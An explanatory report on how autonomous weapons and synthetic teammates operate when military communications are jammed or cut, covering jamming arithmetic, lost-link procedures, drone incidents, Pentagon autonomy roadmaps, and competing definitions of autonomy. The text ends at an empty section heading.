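# Autonomous Weapons and Synthetic Teammates When Communications Are Denied

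## What happens to a military machine when its communications are cut?

Autonomous weapons are weapons that can select and attack targets without further instructions once a person has activated them. Synthetic teammates are software agents that take a person's place on a team. Armed forces say they want such systems partly because they expect to lose contact with their machines in wartime. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as a possible way to operate where poor or absent communications might stop traditional systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Mica Endsley, then the outgoing chief scientist of the US Air Force, said remotely piloted aircraft needed autonomy to continue a mission after losing contact with their operators on the ground.

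A setting is "communications-denied" when links do not work at all, whether because an enemy has cut them, water or rock blocks them, or a commander has chosen silence. In a "degraded" setting, links work only partly or some of the time. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that most of their future operations will face one of these conditions. The defence contractor Leidos and several technology firms supported his study, and they have a stake in that forecast.

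### Three connections that can fail separately

The operator link carries commands from a person to a machine and sends video and status reports back. Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2025, notes that all but a few drones need a person to steer, navigate, operate the camera and guide the final approach to a target. When the small explosive-carrying drones common in Ukraine lose this link, their attacks usually fail.

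The inter-vehicle link connects the machines in a group, which use it to share positions and sightings and to divide up the work. It can keep working when the operator link fails, and a hill between two vehicles can break it while both are still in touch with their operators.

Satellite navigation, such as GPS, is separate from the links that connect a machine to people and other machines. The receiver calculates its position from satellite signals and transmits nothing. A drone may therefore lose either GPS or the link to its pilot and still have the other. Losing both is worse than losing one. DroneUp, a civil drone operator, warns in a manual that an aircraft that loses both will land immediately and may drift with the wind as it descends. Corbett suggests that military drones could fall back on motion sensors and on matching camera images to a map they build as they fly, but he considers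 navigation without satellites an open research field.

### What breaks a link

Enemy jamming is the best-known cause of lost communications. A jammer transmits on a receiver's frequency so strongly that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal meant for it. Daniels adds cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons, which attack the network the radio connects to.

A vehicle beyond the horizon usually reaches its operator through a relay, such as a satellite or another aircraft, and one relay may serve many vehicles, so a single failure can cut off many at once. This can happen without enemy action. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, says that when the Starlink satellite network failed worldwide in August 2025, two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats on a test off California lost their communications, and operations stopped for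 almost an hour.

Geography also breaks links. Above a few tens of megahertz, two radios generally need a clear line of sight, so hills, buildings and the curve of the earth limit range. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within a very short distance, so submerged vehicles communicate mostly by sound. Sound carries little data and takes nearly seven seconds to travel 10 km underwater.

Commanders sometimes cut the links themselves, because an enemy with the right receiver can locate a transmitter from its signals. Teaching slides from the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* describe missiles that detect a radar's signals and follow them to the radar. A contributor to C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, cites the war in Ukraine to argue that constant communication now exposes command posts to attack and that silence lowers the risk of detection.

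### Why jamming favours the nearer transmitter

Radio power spreads out as it travels. In free space it covers an area that grows with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away collects a quarter of the power. Compare a jammer with an operator on this basis, give them equal antennas, and the ratio of jamming to signal at the receiver is

J/S = (Pj / Ps) × (ds / dj)²

where Pj and Ps are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the operator, and dj and ds are their distances from the receiver.

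Suppose an operator with a 1-watt transmitter is 10 km from a drone, and a 10-watt jammer is 5 km from it. The jammer has ten times the power, and being half as far away makes its signal another four times stronger. At the drone, the jamming is therefore 40 times stronger than the operator's signal, or 16 decibels stronger (on this logarithmic scale, every 10 decibels is a factor of ten). Receivers can often work with a signal weaker than the interference. In one of the Academy's exercises, a missile's radio needs a signal at least 0.06 times as strong as the jamming. The operator's signal here is only 1/40, or 0.025, times as strong, so even that receiver would fail.

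The operator could match the jammer by raising power from 1 watt to 40, or by moving to about 1.6 km from the drone. Electronic-warfare specialists call overcoming jamming in this way "burn-through."

Distance matters more near the ground, where signals reflected from the earth interfere with the direct ones. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, an article in the electronic warfare trade journal JED, uses a formula in which power falls with the fourth power of distance. Under that formula, the jammer in the example would be 160 times stronger. In a separate case from the article, a jammer is 4 km from a radio, and a friendly transmitter must be within about 2.5 km of the radio to match it. If the jammer moves 1 km closer, the transmitter must be within about 1.9 km.

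The textbook *EW 102* stresses that only receivers can be jammed. The two directions of a link can therefore fail separately. As a drone flies towards an enemy, it moves away from its operator and nearer to the jammer, so its command receiver becomes steadily more vulnerable. Its video may still get through, because the receiver for it is at the ground station, which may be far behind the front. GPS reception is vulnerable everywhere on the battlefield, since the satellites orbit about 20,000 km up and any jammer is far closer.

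By the same arithmetic, a group of machines can resist jamming if they are close together. If two drones with 1-watt radios are half a kilometre apart and the 10-watt jammer is 5 km away, the jamming arrives with a tenth of the strength of the neighbour's signal. The drones can still talk to each other after both have lost contact with their operator.

### Return, wait, abort or continue

People choose in advance what a machine will do if it loses the link to its operator, which is called its lost-link behaviour. According to a NASA study by Fern et al., uncrewed aircraft usually fly a preset route back to base, where a short-range radio can pick them up again, but procedures vary substantially between aircraft and missions. Under US air traffic rules, set out in the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, the procedure should include a route, orbit points, altitudes and places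 to end the flight if recovery is impossible.

Returning saves the vehicle but abandons the mission, and it requires working navigation and software. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost contact with its operators in Maryland and flew 32 km in the wrong direction, into restricted airspace near Washington. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, FlightGlobal reported. According to DefenceTalk, air defence commanders were close to sending up fighters when operators regained control. An admiral said the commanders had faced a choice between letting the helicopter run out of fuel and shooting it down, perhaps over a populated area.

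Waiting gives the link time to recover, but it uses fuel and leaves the machine exposed to anyone watching, so it suits short interruptions. In another DroneUp procedure, a delivery drone that loses contact with its control station on the way out holds position until its battery runs low. If it is already heading home, it continues its flight plan.

Aborting means landing or ending the flight immediately, wherever the machine is. This limits how far a faulty machine can stray, but the machine may be lost, someone underneath may be hurt, or an enemy may collect the wreck.

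A machine that continues after losing contact can still complete its mission, but nobody can correct it or call it back when circumstances change. The Evo Tactical, a small military drone, continues by default when it has a mission plan to follow. *Data link loss failsafe trigger*, from the manual by its maker, DeltaQuad, explains that crews should expect to lose communications. For reconnaissance, Corbett imagines drones that combine continuing and returning. They search their assigned areas without contact, then fly back towards the operator until the link returns and they can report. He writes that no single military system yet combines the abilities this needs.

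Each of these behaviours is only as good as the plan loaded before the link failed. A Department of Defense report describes the loss of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, in 2017. Unintentional interference broke the link from the aircraft to the ground just after one crew had handed control to another for landing. The new crew could not load its own emergency route, so the aircraft flew the old one, away from the airfield. The previous crew had not deleted the outdated waypoints, and the aircraft did not have enough fuel to reach them all. It crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the link failed.

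Sometimes a drone that loses contact does not carry out its preset behaviour. A US Army Shadow that should have returned or circled after losing contact in Arizona flew on instead, and a hiker found it near Denver, 623 miles away, according to The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017). It carried cameras but no weapons. In September 2009, an armed Reaper that had lost contact with its controllers headed for Tajikistan, and a US fighter hit its engine with a missile before it could leave Afghan airspace, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*. These cases don't show how often such failures happen, because drones that lose their link and return safely rarely make the news.

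Sources differ on whether to call a machine on a preset route "autonomous". *UAS Loss of Link (UL2) Standardization*, a student project at George Mason University, calls any aircraft that has lost its link autonomous. Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026), in *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, reserve the word for systems that interpret their surroundings and choose actions, and would call a fixed response to a defined input "automatic". They warn that a commander who thinks a remotely controlled machine is autonomous will overestimate what it can do once communications fail.

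### Keeping the link instead

Better communications can also counter jamming. A relay near the vehicles shortens the distance in the jamming ratio and can carry a signal over a hill, but it is also a target and has limited capacity. In Navy tests in April 2025, before the worldwide outage, Starlink had trouble carrying the data needed to control several vehicles at once, according to a safety report that Reuters reviewed. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of such a cheap and widespread service still outweigh the risk.

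Directional antennas concentrate power towards the intended receiver and pick up less signal from other directions. They must stay pointed the right way while the sender and receiver move, and they help least when the jammer is in the same direction as the friendly station.

Frequency-hopping radios change channel in a sequence that the sender and receiver both know. SINCGARS, a US military radio, hops 111 times a second, so a jammer on one channel disrupts it only briefly each time. A related method, spread spectrum, spreads a message over a band too wide for the jammer to cover with enough power. Hughes (2026) writes in *Keeping the link* that modern jammers can learn a hopping pattern and follow it. He works for a company that sells radios, so he has a reason to stress the weakness of older ones, but the contest he describes between radios and jammers has no obvious end.

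Drones in Ukraine use fibre-optic cable instead of radio, unreeling it behind them as they fly. Corbett mentions photographs of treetops littered with it. Jamming cannot disrupt the signal in the cable, but the cable's length limits the drone's range, and it can snag or break. Satellite navigation is still vulnerable to jamming.

### Older weapons that work without a link

Weapons that find a target on their own after release have been in service since at least 1943, when torpedoes that steer towards a ship's noise were introduced. Israel's Harpy, in use since the 1990s, is a loitering munition (a weapon that circles an area before it attacks) that dives on radars when it detects their transmissions. Neither weapon needs a link to an operator after launch.

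Torpedoes and the Harpy can operate without a link because their task is narrow. A torpedo follows a sound and a Harpy follows a type of signal, and a person chooses beforehand where and when to release each one. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, concedes that older autonomous systems had tragic accidents but says engineers could reconstruct their logic afterwards. By contrast, it says, developers train machine-learning systems on examples and cannot reliably predict how they will behave in unfamiliar conditions. The older weapons therefore support the claim that weapons can operate without a link, but offer much less support for sending such weapons into towns or against targets that are hard to tell from civilians.

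### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually describes human involvement in terms of a "loop", meaning the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the expression back to at least a 1965 review for NASA and quotes definitions that Human Rights Watch published in 2012. With a human "in the loop", a weapon uses force only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", it can select targets and attack by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", it selects targets and attacks without any human input.

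The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to US policy categories, but they fit the question of communications only loosely. It classes "fire-and-forget" missiles as in the loop because a person has selected the target, although the operator may have no way to reach the missile in flight. On-the-loop supervision does need a link, because the operator must be able to halt an attack. If the link fails, the weapon is out of the loop even though its software has not changed, unless its lost-link behaviour stops it from attacking.

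Whether a person is "in the loop" also depends on which steps the loop includes. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and AI, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that uses its own radar to find the target late in its flight. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance that follows. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, raises the same problem with a fighter pilot who "calls plays" for uncrewed aircraft flying alongside. One could describe that pilot as in the loop or on it, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of it. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop the phrase, partly because it sets no standard for how well a person must understand or control the decision.

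A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The "or" matters when communications fail, because a commander can give approval before launch but can't oversee the weapon live once the link is lost.

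## What do the military research roadmaps propose?

Between 2012 and 2019, US defence officials and their scientific advisers published studies and plans for more autonomous uncrewed vehicles. They wanted machines that could keep working when communications failed, and they also hoped to use fewer staff, react faster and keep people out of danger. The most specific deadlines in these plans are for better communications links, which would reduce the need for machines to work alone.

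None of these documents was binding. The Defense Science Board is a committee that independently advises the Secretary of Defense, and the Air Force's chief scientist is also only an adviser. The Pentagon's roadmap carried more weight, but it was guidance for the Army, Navy and Air Force, which run their own programmes.

### Calls to use more autonomy

The first of these studies was the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), the board thought the military was underusing autonomy, by which it meant automating particular functions within programmed limits. The study's co-chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), wrote in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* that the Pentagon had asked them to look for opportunities the services had missed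 and ways to cut the cost of weapons and the number of people deployed forward.

*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) summarised the board's main recommendations. Planners should work out how people and machines share a task and how responsibility passes between them during a mission. Buyers should purchase the software that makes a vehicle autonomous separately from the vehicle. New methods should be developed for testing such systems.

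Buying the software separately would let a force improve how a vehicle behaves out of contact without replacing the vehicle. The Department of Defense admitted in its later roadmap that it had not put enough emphasis on modular systems, whose parts and software can be swapped. Its laboratories were trying to add interchangeable parts to older equipment, often without the rights to the technical data they needed.

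In 2014 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board to look at autonomy again. Zenko's *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems* quotes the instructions, which were to identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems holding back wider use. The board produced its *Summer Study on Autonomy* in 2016. David, Nielsen and Llorens summarise it in *Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy*, describing both substantial military benefits and "potential perils".

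This time the board proposed specific projects, including undersea vehicles to counter mines, small aircraft to support ground troops, and software agents to gather intelligence on cyber threats, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting. Popular Science's *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous Robot War* describes a more ambitious proposal for a hidden network of smart mines and undersea vehicles that would blockade an area of sea and distinguish fishing boats from warships. Underwater communication links are so poor that operators ashore would struggle to check those identifications in time.

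The board also set a safety condition, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* quotes. Humans "and/or machines" must be able to tell whether a deployed system is working reliably and within its abilities, and to act if it is not. When the operator link is down, only the machine itself or others nearby can make that check. The federation adds that the board did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth, though these are the worst failures the safeguard would have to catch.

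C4ISRNET (2016) reported that the board expected autonomous weapons to meet scepticism and resistance. The board pointed out that the US directive does not forbid developing lethal autonomous weapons, though it requires a much stricter review. The Department of Defense later cited the board's study in its roadmap and argued there that autonomous systems could act faster than people in missile defence and could protect themselves against cyberattacks.

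### The four challenge areas

Bornstein led the Autonomy Community of Interest, a group of scientists, engineers and purchasing staff who coordinated autonomy research across the Pentagon. At an industry conference in March 2015 he divided the work into four areas:

- Machine perception, reasoning and intelligence. Machines should understand their surroundings well enough to need much less human help.
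- Human/autonomous system interaction and collaboration. People and machines should share an understanding of the situation, and people should trust a machine only as far as its performance justifies.
- Scalable teaming of autonomous systems. Groups of different machines should divide a mission among themselves and reorganise when members join or are lost.
- Test, evaluation, validation and verification. Engineers should be able to show that systems will behave acceptably even if they learn, adapt and meet conditions that nobody tested.

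Bornstein gave six reasons for the research: needing fewer staff, responding quickly at any hour, working in harsh environments, taking on new missions, medical care and logistics. He did not list lost communications as a reason, but he mentioned communications under the teaming of machines, where one hard problem was getting a group to organise itself in a way that is "robust to limited communications" and incomplete information.

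He sorted the expected advances into "near term", "mid term" and "far term" without giving years. In the near term, for example, one person would supervise a group of machines. In the far term, groups of smart munitions would coordinate in flight.

The Pentagon's 2015 budget included $149 million for this research. Bornstein's chart appears to show $73 million for work on collaboration between people and machines, $51 million for perception and reasoning, $13 million for teaming between machines, and $9 million for testing. The work on teaming between machines covered limited communications.

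The group also ran seven pilot projects, ranging from laboratory proofs of concept to early trials of components. An Air Force team was working towards a demonstration in which three small drones would search for and track targets together without a user or a central controller. An Army team gave a ground robot an early ability to choose new goals in unexpected situations. Another Air Force team designed an interface through which an operator could "call a play" for several vehicles or take manual control of one. The Army robot and the three drones could in principle keep working after losing contact with their operators, but the interface is useful only when the operator can communicate with the vehicles.

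Two years later, Larry Schuette's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* presented the group's plans at the same annual conference. Schuette added "transparency" to the goal of well-judged trust and made collaboration a separate goal. His list of seven "enduring gaps" was the same as Bornstein's, including planning in uncertain conditions, decentralised cooperation among large groups of machines, and ways to assess systems that change their behaviour as they learn. Schuette may have reused the earlier slide, and two years is a short time in research, but the repeated list shows that the group was not yet ready to call any of these problems solved.

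### The Air Force's plan for teams

Endsley, the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, wrote more directly about jamming in the first volume of the service's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015). She listed unreliable control links as one of four situations in which remotely piloted aircraft would act on their own, along with danger to people, a need for speed, and new kinds of operation such as swarms. She proposed similar methods for satellites, so that a network under attack could rearrange itself and preserve its essential services.

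Endsley wrote that for the next 30 years most systems would be only partly autonomous, and most operations would still need machines to receive commands from people and coordinate with them. She doubted that software would soon be able to handle every situation that weather, equipment failures and an enemy could create. Even if it could, commanders would still need to direct the machines and coordinate them with other forces. She therefore wanted designers to build teams in which people and machines could pass control of a task back and forth.

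In Endsley's proposal, the person would normally decide when to hand over a task. The machine could take over on its own if the pilot was unconscious, communications had failed, there was no time to involve the person, or something serious such as a collision was about to happen. In all these cases she wanted the system to show the person what it was doing and allow a manual override, but a remote operator cannot see what the system is doing or override it when the link is down.

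Endsley left the subject of communications links for a planned third volume. Her successor, Greg Zacharias, led the second. That volume, *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), lists being able to operate with "denied or degraded communications links" as one of six general benefits of autonomy. The others include reacting faster, working in riskier places and needing fewer people.

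They illustrate the benefits with an attack on an area that has strong air defences. Crewed and uncrewed aircraft fly together, and the uncrewed ones scout, jam radars and strike. A reconnaissance aircraft may also act as a jammer, and a strike aircraft may give itself a new task as the mission develops. The aircraft share new information about threats and adjust their plans. The operation therefore depends on at least some links between aircraft continuing to work, although the enemy has every reason to jam them. Their wider vision of a "ubiquitously networked" Air Force faces the same difficulty.

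Zacharias and colleagues make six sets of recommendations, covering how autonomous systems should behave, how engineers should design them, which problems to work on, how to develop solutions, how to organise the staff, and how to share data and knowledge. Their clearest target is for the Air Force to have ten times as many AI specialists after four years. They also propose a new Autonomy Capabilities Team at the Air Force Research Laboratory.

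### The Pentagon's plan to 2042

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* covers all the military services from 2017 to 2042. Its four themes are interoperability, autonomy, secure networks, and human-machine collaboration. The department had requested about $4.2 billion for uncrewed systems in 2017, so the plan covered large existing programs as well as future research.

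Much AI software ran in remote data centres, which a vehicle cannot use when its links are down. For the near term, the department advised heavy use of cloud computing, which could make vehicles more dependent on their links unless engineers adapted the software to run on board. It expected to put more of this software on board in the "mid term", once the software needed less space and power.

The department also wanted vehicles to recover from a cyberattack, or keep working through it, instead of relying only on defences meant to keep attackers out. It reasoned that defences that depend on a network would fail where vehicles had no communications.

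The department also set a mid-term goal of quickly reconciling a vehicle's information and plans with those of its commanders when contact returns. While out of contact, the vehicle may collect information that its commanders don't have, and they may change a plan that it is still following. Designers were also to test control stations with degraded communications and develop ways for several vehicles to relay signals and restore a lost link.

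In the mid term, the department expected "robotic wingmen" to accompany crewed aircraft, ground vehicles and ships. In the far term, it expected people to work in teams with nearly fully autonomous systems in contested areas, where swarms of drones might scout for soldiers or carry out air strikes.

The roadmap's year-by-year deadlines are for moving data. By 2021 the department wanted to distribute video and other sensor data in near real time. Relays for small drones and similar systems would follow in 2022, shared satellite gateways in 2023, and encrypted radios and a common view of the whole network in 2024. Communications that resist jamming and are harder to detect were due last, by the "mid-2020s".

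The department therefore planned to improve its network for relatively safe conditions before preparing it for enemy attacks. Nobody was jamming the network during the Starlink failure of August 2025, so that failure does not show whether the department met its target for jam-resistant links.

A list of Air Force research interests for 2021, published on the Defense Innovation Marketplace, a Pentagon website for industry, has the same mixture of aims. It includes self-repairing networks and software that helps people at small forward bases continue planning when their connection to an operations centre is degraded or under attack.

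### How the plans use "communications-denied" and "synthetic teammate"

The phrase "communications-denied" is rare in the roadmaps. The Department of Defense used it or close variants mainly when discussing cloud computing and cyberattacks. Bornstein wrote of "limited communications", Endsley of unreliable links, and Zacharias and colleagues of links that are "denied or degraded". These terms describe different engineering problems. Machines that can exchange a few short messages can still agree on who does what, but without any contact, each must rely on earlier plans and what it can sense.

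The term "synthetic teammate" comes from laboratory research on teams. It does not appear in the Pentagon roadmap's chapters on autonomy and teaming, or in the presentations by Bornstein and Schuette. Planners preferred "teammate" and "wingman", and used both loosely. The department predicted that robots would "evolve from tools into full teammates", but conceded that it had not fully defined their tasks. A wingman in these plans may be just an aircraft that carries extra equipment for a pilot, whereas a synthetic teammate fills a person's role and coordinates with the rest of the team.

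### Allied plans and China

US allies have also made teams of people and machines central to their plans. The British Ministry of Defence's concept note *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) argues that military advantage will depend on combining people, AI and robots effectively. The Australian Army's *Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2018) aims to use such teams to give a small army the effect of a larger one. NATO adopted an *Autonomy Implementation Plan* in October 2022 to guide its members' work on autonomous systems.

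For China, the best-known public document is the national AI plan that the State Council issued in July 2017. Zacharias and colleagues report that it aimed for equality with the United States by 2020 and world dominance by 2030, though English translations usually give the 2030 goal more narrowly, as becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan covers business and internal security as well as defence, and encourages Chinese companies to buy and invest in firms abroad. It is good evidence of national ambition in AI but gives little indication of what Chinese forces want their machines to do when an enemy jams them.

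### Agreements, differences and missed dates

The US planners agree that people should keep authority over the use of force. Endsley called human decisions about force "a fundamental requirement". The Department of Defense expected armed machines to find, track and rank targets while an operator decided whether to attack. But the planners also wanted machines for places where communications fail. These two aims conflict most when the machine is armed and its operator is remote.

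The Pentagon was clearly more optimistic than Endsley about how far autonomy would go. Endsley forecast mostly partial autonomy over 30 years, to about 2045. In the last phase of its roadmap, which ends in 2042, the Pentagon expected nearly fully autonomous vehicles and machines with "human-like intelligence". Both could be right if a few advanced systems serve beside many simpler ones.

It is hard to judge whether the planners got what they asked for, because neither Bornstein nor the department said how long a vehicle should be able to work without contact or how often it should complete its mission.

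The department expected a substantial update of the US directive on autonomous weapons in late 2017, mostly to clarify definitions and procedures, but the revision came in 2023.

### From research plans to a new command

By 2023 the Pentagon had shifted its attention from research to buying large numbers of drones. In August of that year Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced the Replicator initiative. She promised to field several thousand autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 the programme had delivered hundreds. This shortfall was easy to see because Replicator, unlike most earlier plans, had set a number and a deadline. The Pentagon passed the work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

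On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, led by a four-star officer, the highest rank now in use. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Pentagon had approved the command's mission. The command is to work with industry to build and maintain affordable uncrewed systems in large numbers, adapt them quickly and win "the cost exchange" by making the fighting more expensive for the enemy than for the United States. The mission statement that Vincent quotes does not mention working without communications.

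A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued a one-page memo on 30 November that set four main deadlines. By 4 December 2026, the team was to send instructions to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics. By the end of December, it was to consult Congress on the command's powers, including the power to buy equipment. The Pentagon was to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command was to reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027.

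Creating such a command requires a law, so the last date depends partly on Congress. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would let the work begin, but only with powers that Hegseth already holds.

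## When does a military document call an action autonomous?

Military documents use "autonomous" in two main ways. Some reserve it for machines that can work out for themselves how to reach a goal. Others apply it to any weapon that picks and attacks targets without further instructions, however simple its software. A drone that has lost contact with its operator can therefore be autonomous under one definition and automated under another.

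### Levels of automation

Engineers first tried to measure autonomy on a scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in a 1978 study of undersea robots. In its familiar form, at level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

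These levels assume that the person and the machine can communicate. If the link fails at level 5, the machine never receives approval and does nothing. If it fails at level 6, the person cannot object, so the machine waits and then acts, which in practice puts it at a higher level.

A single number also doesn't show how autonomy differs between tasks. The same drone may steer itself, suggest targets for approval and leave every decision about firing to a person. In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop defining levels of autonomy. The second volume of the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* reports that researchers had already struggled to find levels that helped them design or analyse real systems, partly because people adapt to automation in unexpected ways.

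The board wanted designers to specify how people and computers would share decisions, rather than assign a level of autonomy. The split could differ between a pilot and a senior commander, and designers would have to explain the trade-offs of the one they chose. This approach suits lost communications better than a scale does, because engineers can settle who makes each decision when the link is down. But it doesn't give a test for whether a machine is autonomous, and military researchers kept looking for one.

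### Tests of what a machine can work out for itself

In 2013 the Air Force Research Laboratory defined autonomous systems as those that can respond to situations their designers neither programmed nor anticipated. The Pentagon's Autonomy Community of Interest adopted the same definition. Under this test, a drone that returns to base when its link fails is not autonomous, because its designers expected the failure and programmed the response. A drone that finds its landing strip flooded and lands on a nearby road might be autonomous, if its designers had not anticipated the flooding. The classification depends on what the designers foresaw, so planning for more emergencies makes a machine less autonomous, and an outsider may have no way to tell whether it qualifies.

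In 2016, the Defense Science Board instead wrote that an autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach its goals, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. The situation can be one the designers expected, so a drone built to face enemy radars could pass this test by plotting a new route around one. A drone that picks one of three stored routes selects a course of action, but the test also requires it to compose one.

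The board also described autonomy more loosely, as the result of delegating a decision to something with authority to act within set boundaries. Massie (2016), a Royal Air Force officer then working at US Air Force headquarters, points out in *Autonomy and the Future Force* that a broad range of machine tasks would fit this description. Massie compares it to "mission command", in which a commander explains the aim and leaves the method to a subordinate, who reports back for guidance when close to the limits of that authority. A drone without a link can't report back, so somebody must decide beforehand what it should do at the boundary.

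### What to do, but not how

*Autonomous Horizons*, by Zacharias and colleagues, gives a working description of autonomy based on how people direct colleagues, rather than a formal definition. An operator should be able to tell an autonomous system what to do, what not to do, and perhaps why, without explaining how.

For example, a commander might tell a drone to check four bridges (what) without crossing the border (what not), because a supply convoy must cross the river tomorrow (why). The drone would choose its own route and the order of its visits. If it found all four bridges destroyed and had no link to the commander, it might still look for a shallow place where the convoy could cross, because it had been given the reason for the mission.

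The operator should not have to explain how to handle unplanned events either, such as equipment failures or enemy actions. Jamming is an enemy action, so a drone that needs step-by-step instructions for losing its link falls short of this description, at least in that respect.

The same authors set out three kinds of flexibility that they consider central to autonomous behaviour:

- Task flexibility is the ability to change goals as the mission changes. An aircraft might switch from reconnaissance to jamming, or from supporting ground troops to search and rescue.
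- Peer flexibility is the ability to act as a subordinate, an equal or a supervisor. Their example is Auto-GCAS, a system on the F-16 fighter that prevents crashes into the ground. It obeys the pilot until it detects a likely collision, takes control if the pilot ignores its warnings, and later hands control back.
- Cognitive flexibility is the ability to change the method used for a task, either at once or through learning. The authors cite AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go by combining a search through possible moves with neural networks.

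These standards are demanding. In an appendix to the volume, the Air Force Research Laboratory rated eleven systems, from a garage door opener to Google's self-driving car. It credited none with task flexibility or with more than one kind of flexibility. It judged air-to-air and cruise missiles to be automated, because each has a fixed relationship with the person who launched it and does a set task in a programmed way. An autopilot did not qualify as autonomous for similar reasons.

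The ratings are not fully consistent. The laboratory wrote that the Google car could change its task from driving to making an emergency stop, yet did not credit it with task flexibility. It also did not credit AlphaGo with cognitive flexibility, although the main text uses AlphaGo as an example of it. The main text takes precedence where they conflict, but two groups working on the same volume could evidently apply the same three terms differently.

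Helms, a US Air Force test pilot who reviewed the competing definitions in 2017, found a similar dispute over Auto-GCAS. Some specialists would not call it autonomous because it is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. Danette Allen of NASA held that an autonomous system must behave non-deterministically. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz called Auto-GCAS autonomous because it performs its task without human intervention, and they argued that the word has meaning only when the speaker names the task.

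Helms advised pilots to worry less about the label and more about what a person and a machine can do together. He also quoted the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who observed that people stop calling a function automation once a machine has permanently taken it over. If they are right, any definition based on how clever a machine seems will slowly go out of date.

### Tests of what a weapon does

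Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 US directive, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote it in 2023, as Schneider notes in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The directive follows their approach by naming two functions, selecting targets and engaging them.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It may do this using machine learning or a simple rule. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A weapon sent to attack a particular column of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous. The difference matters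 because many autonomous weapons need extra approval from senior officials.

An autonomous weapon is still autonomous even when an operator is watching it and can stop it, because the definition concerns what the weapon can do. If the communications link is lost, the operator can no longer watch or stop the weapon, but its classification does not change.

The boundary also depends on how people use a weapon. The department classes many "fire-and-forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use them so that the sensor will probably find only the chosen target. In Schneider's interview, Horowitz describes a missile that switches on its sensor after flying some distance, detects a radar and destroys it, even if the radar is on a school roof.

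The International Committee of the Red Cross also defines autonomous weapons by function, as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. In its account, a person activates the weapon but does not choose the exact target. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats the definitions used by the United States, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch as variations on one idea, and notes that this idea covers ordinary weapons that have existed for decades. However, the Red Cross regards mines as a crude form of autonomous weapon, whereas the US directive excludes them.

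The Red Cross avoids a test based on sophistication because it sees no clear technical line between automated and autonomous systems. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites this view, from 2019.

Britain's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft set a much higher standard, requiring an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. A House of Lords committee complained the next year that this definition differed from those of most other governments. Under such a definition, a country can promise not to build autonomous weapons and still build weapons that find and attack targets on their own.

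China's 2018 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva was narrower still. It described lethal autonomous weapons as having five features: they are lethal, people do not intervene at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on weapons with all five features would add little. American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI unofficially since 2019 and found they needed parallel glossaries to understand each other, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

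### One drone, four versions

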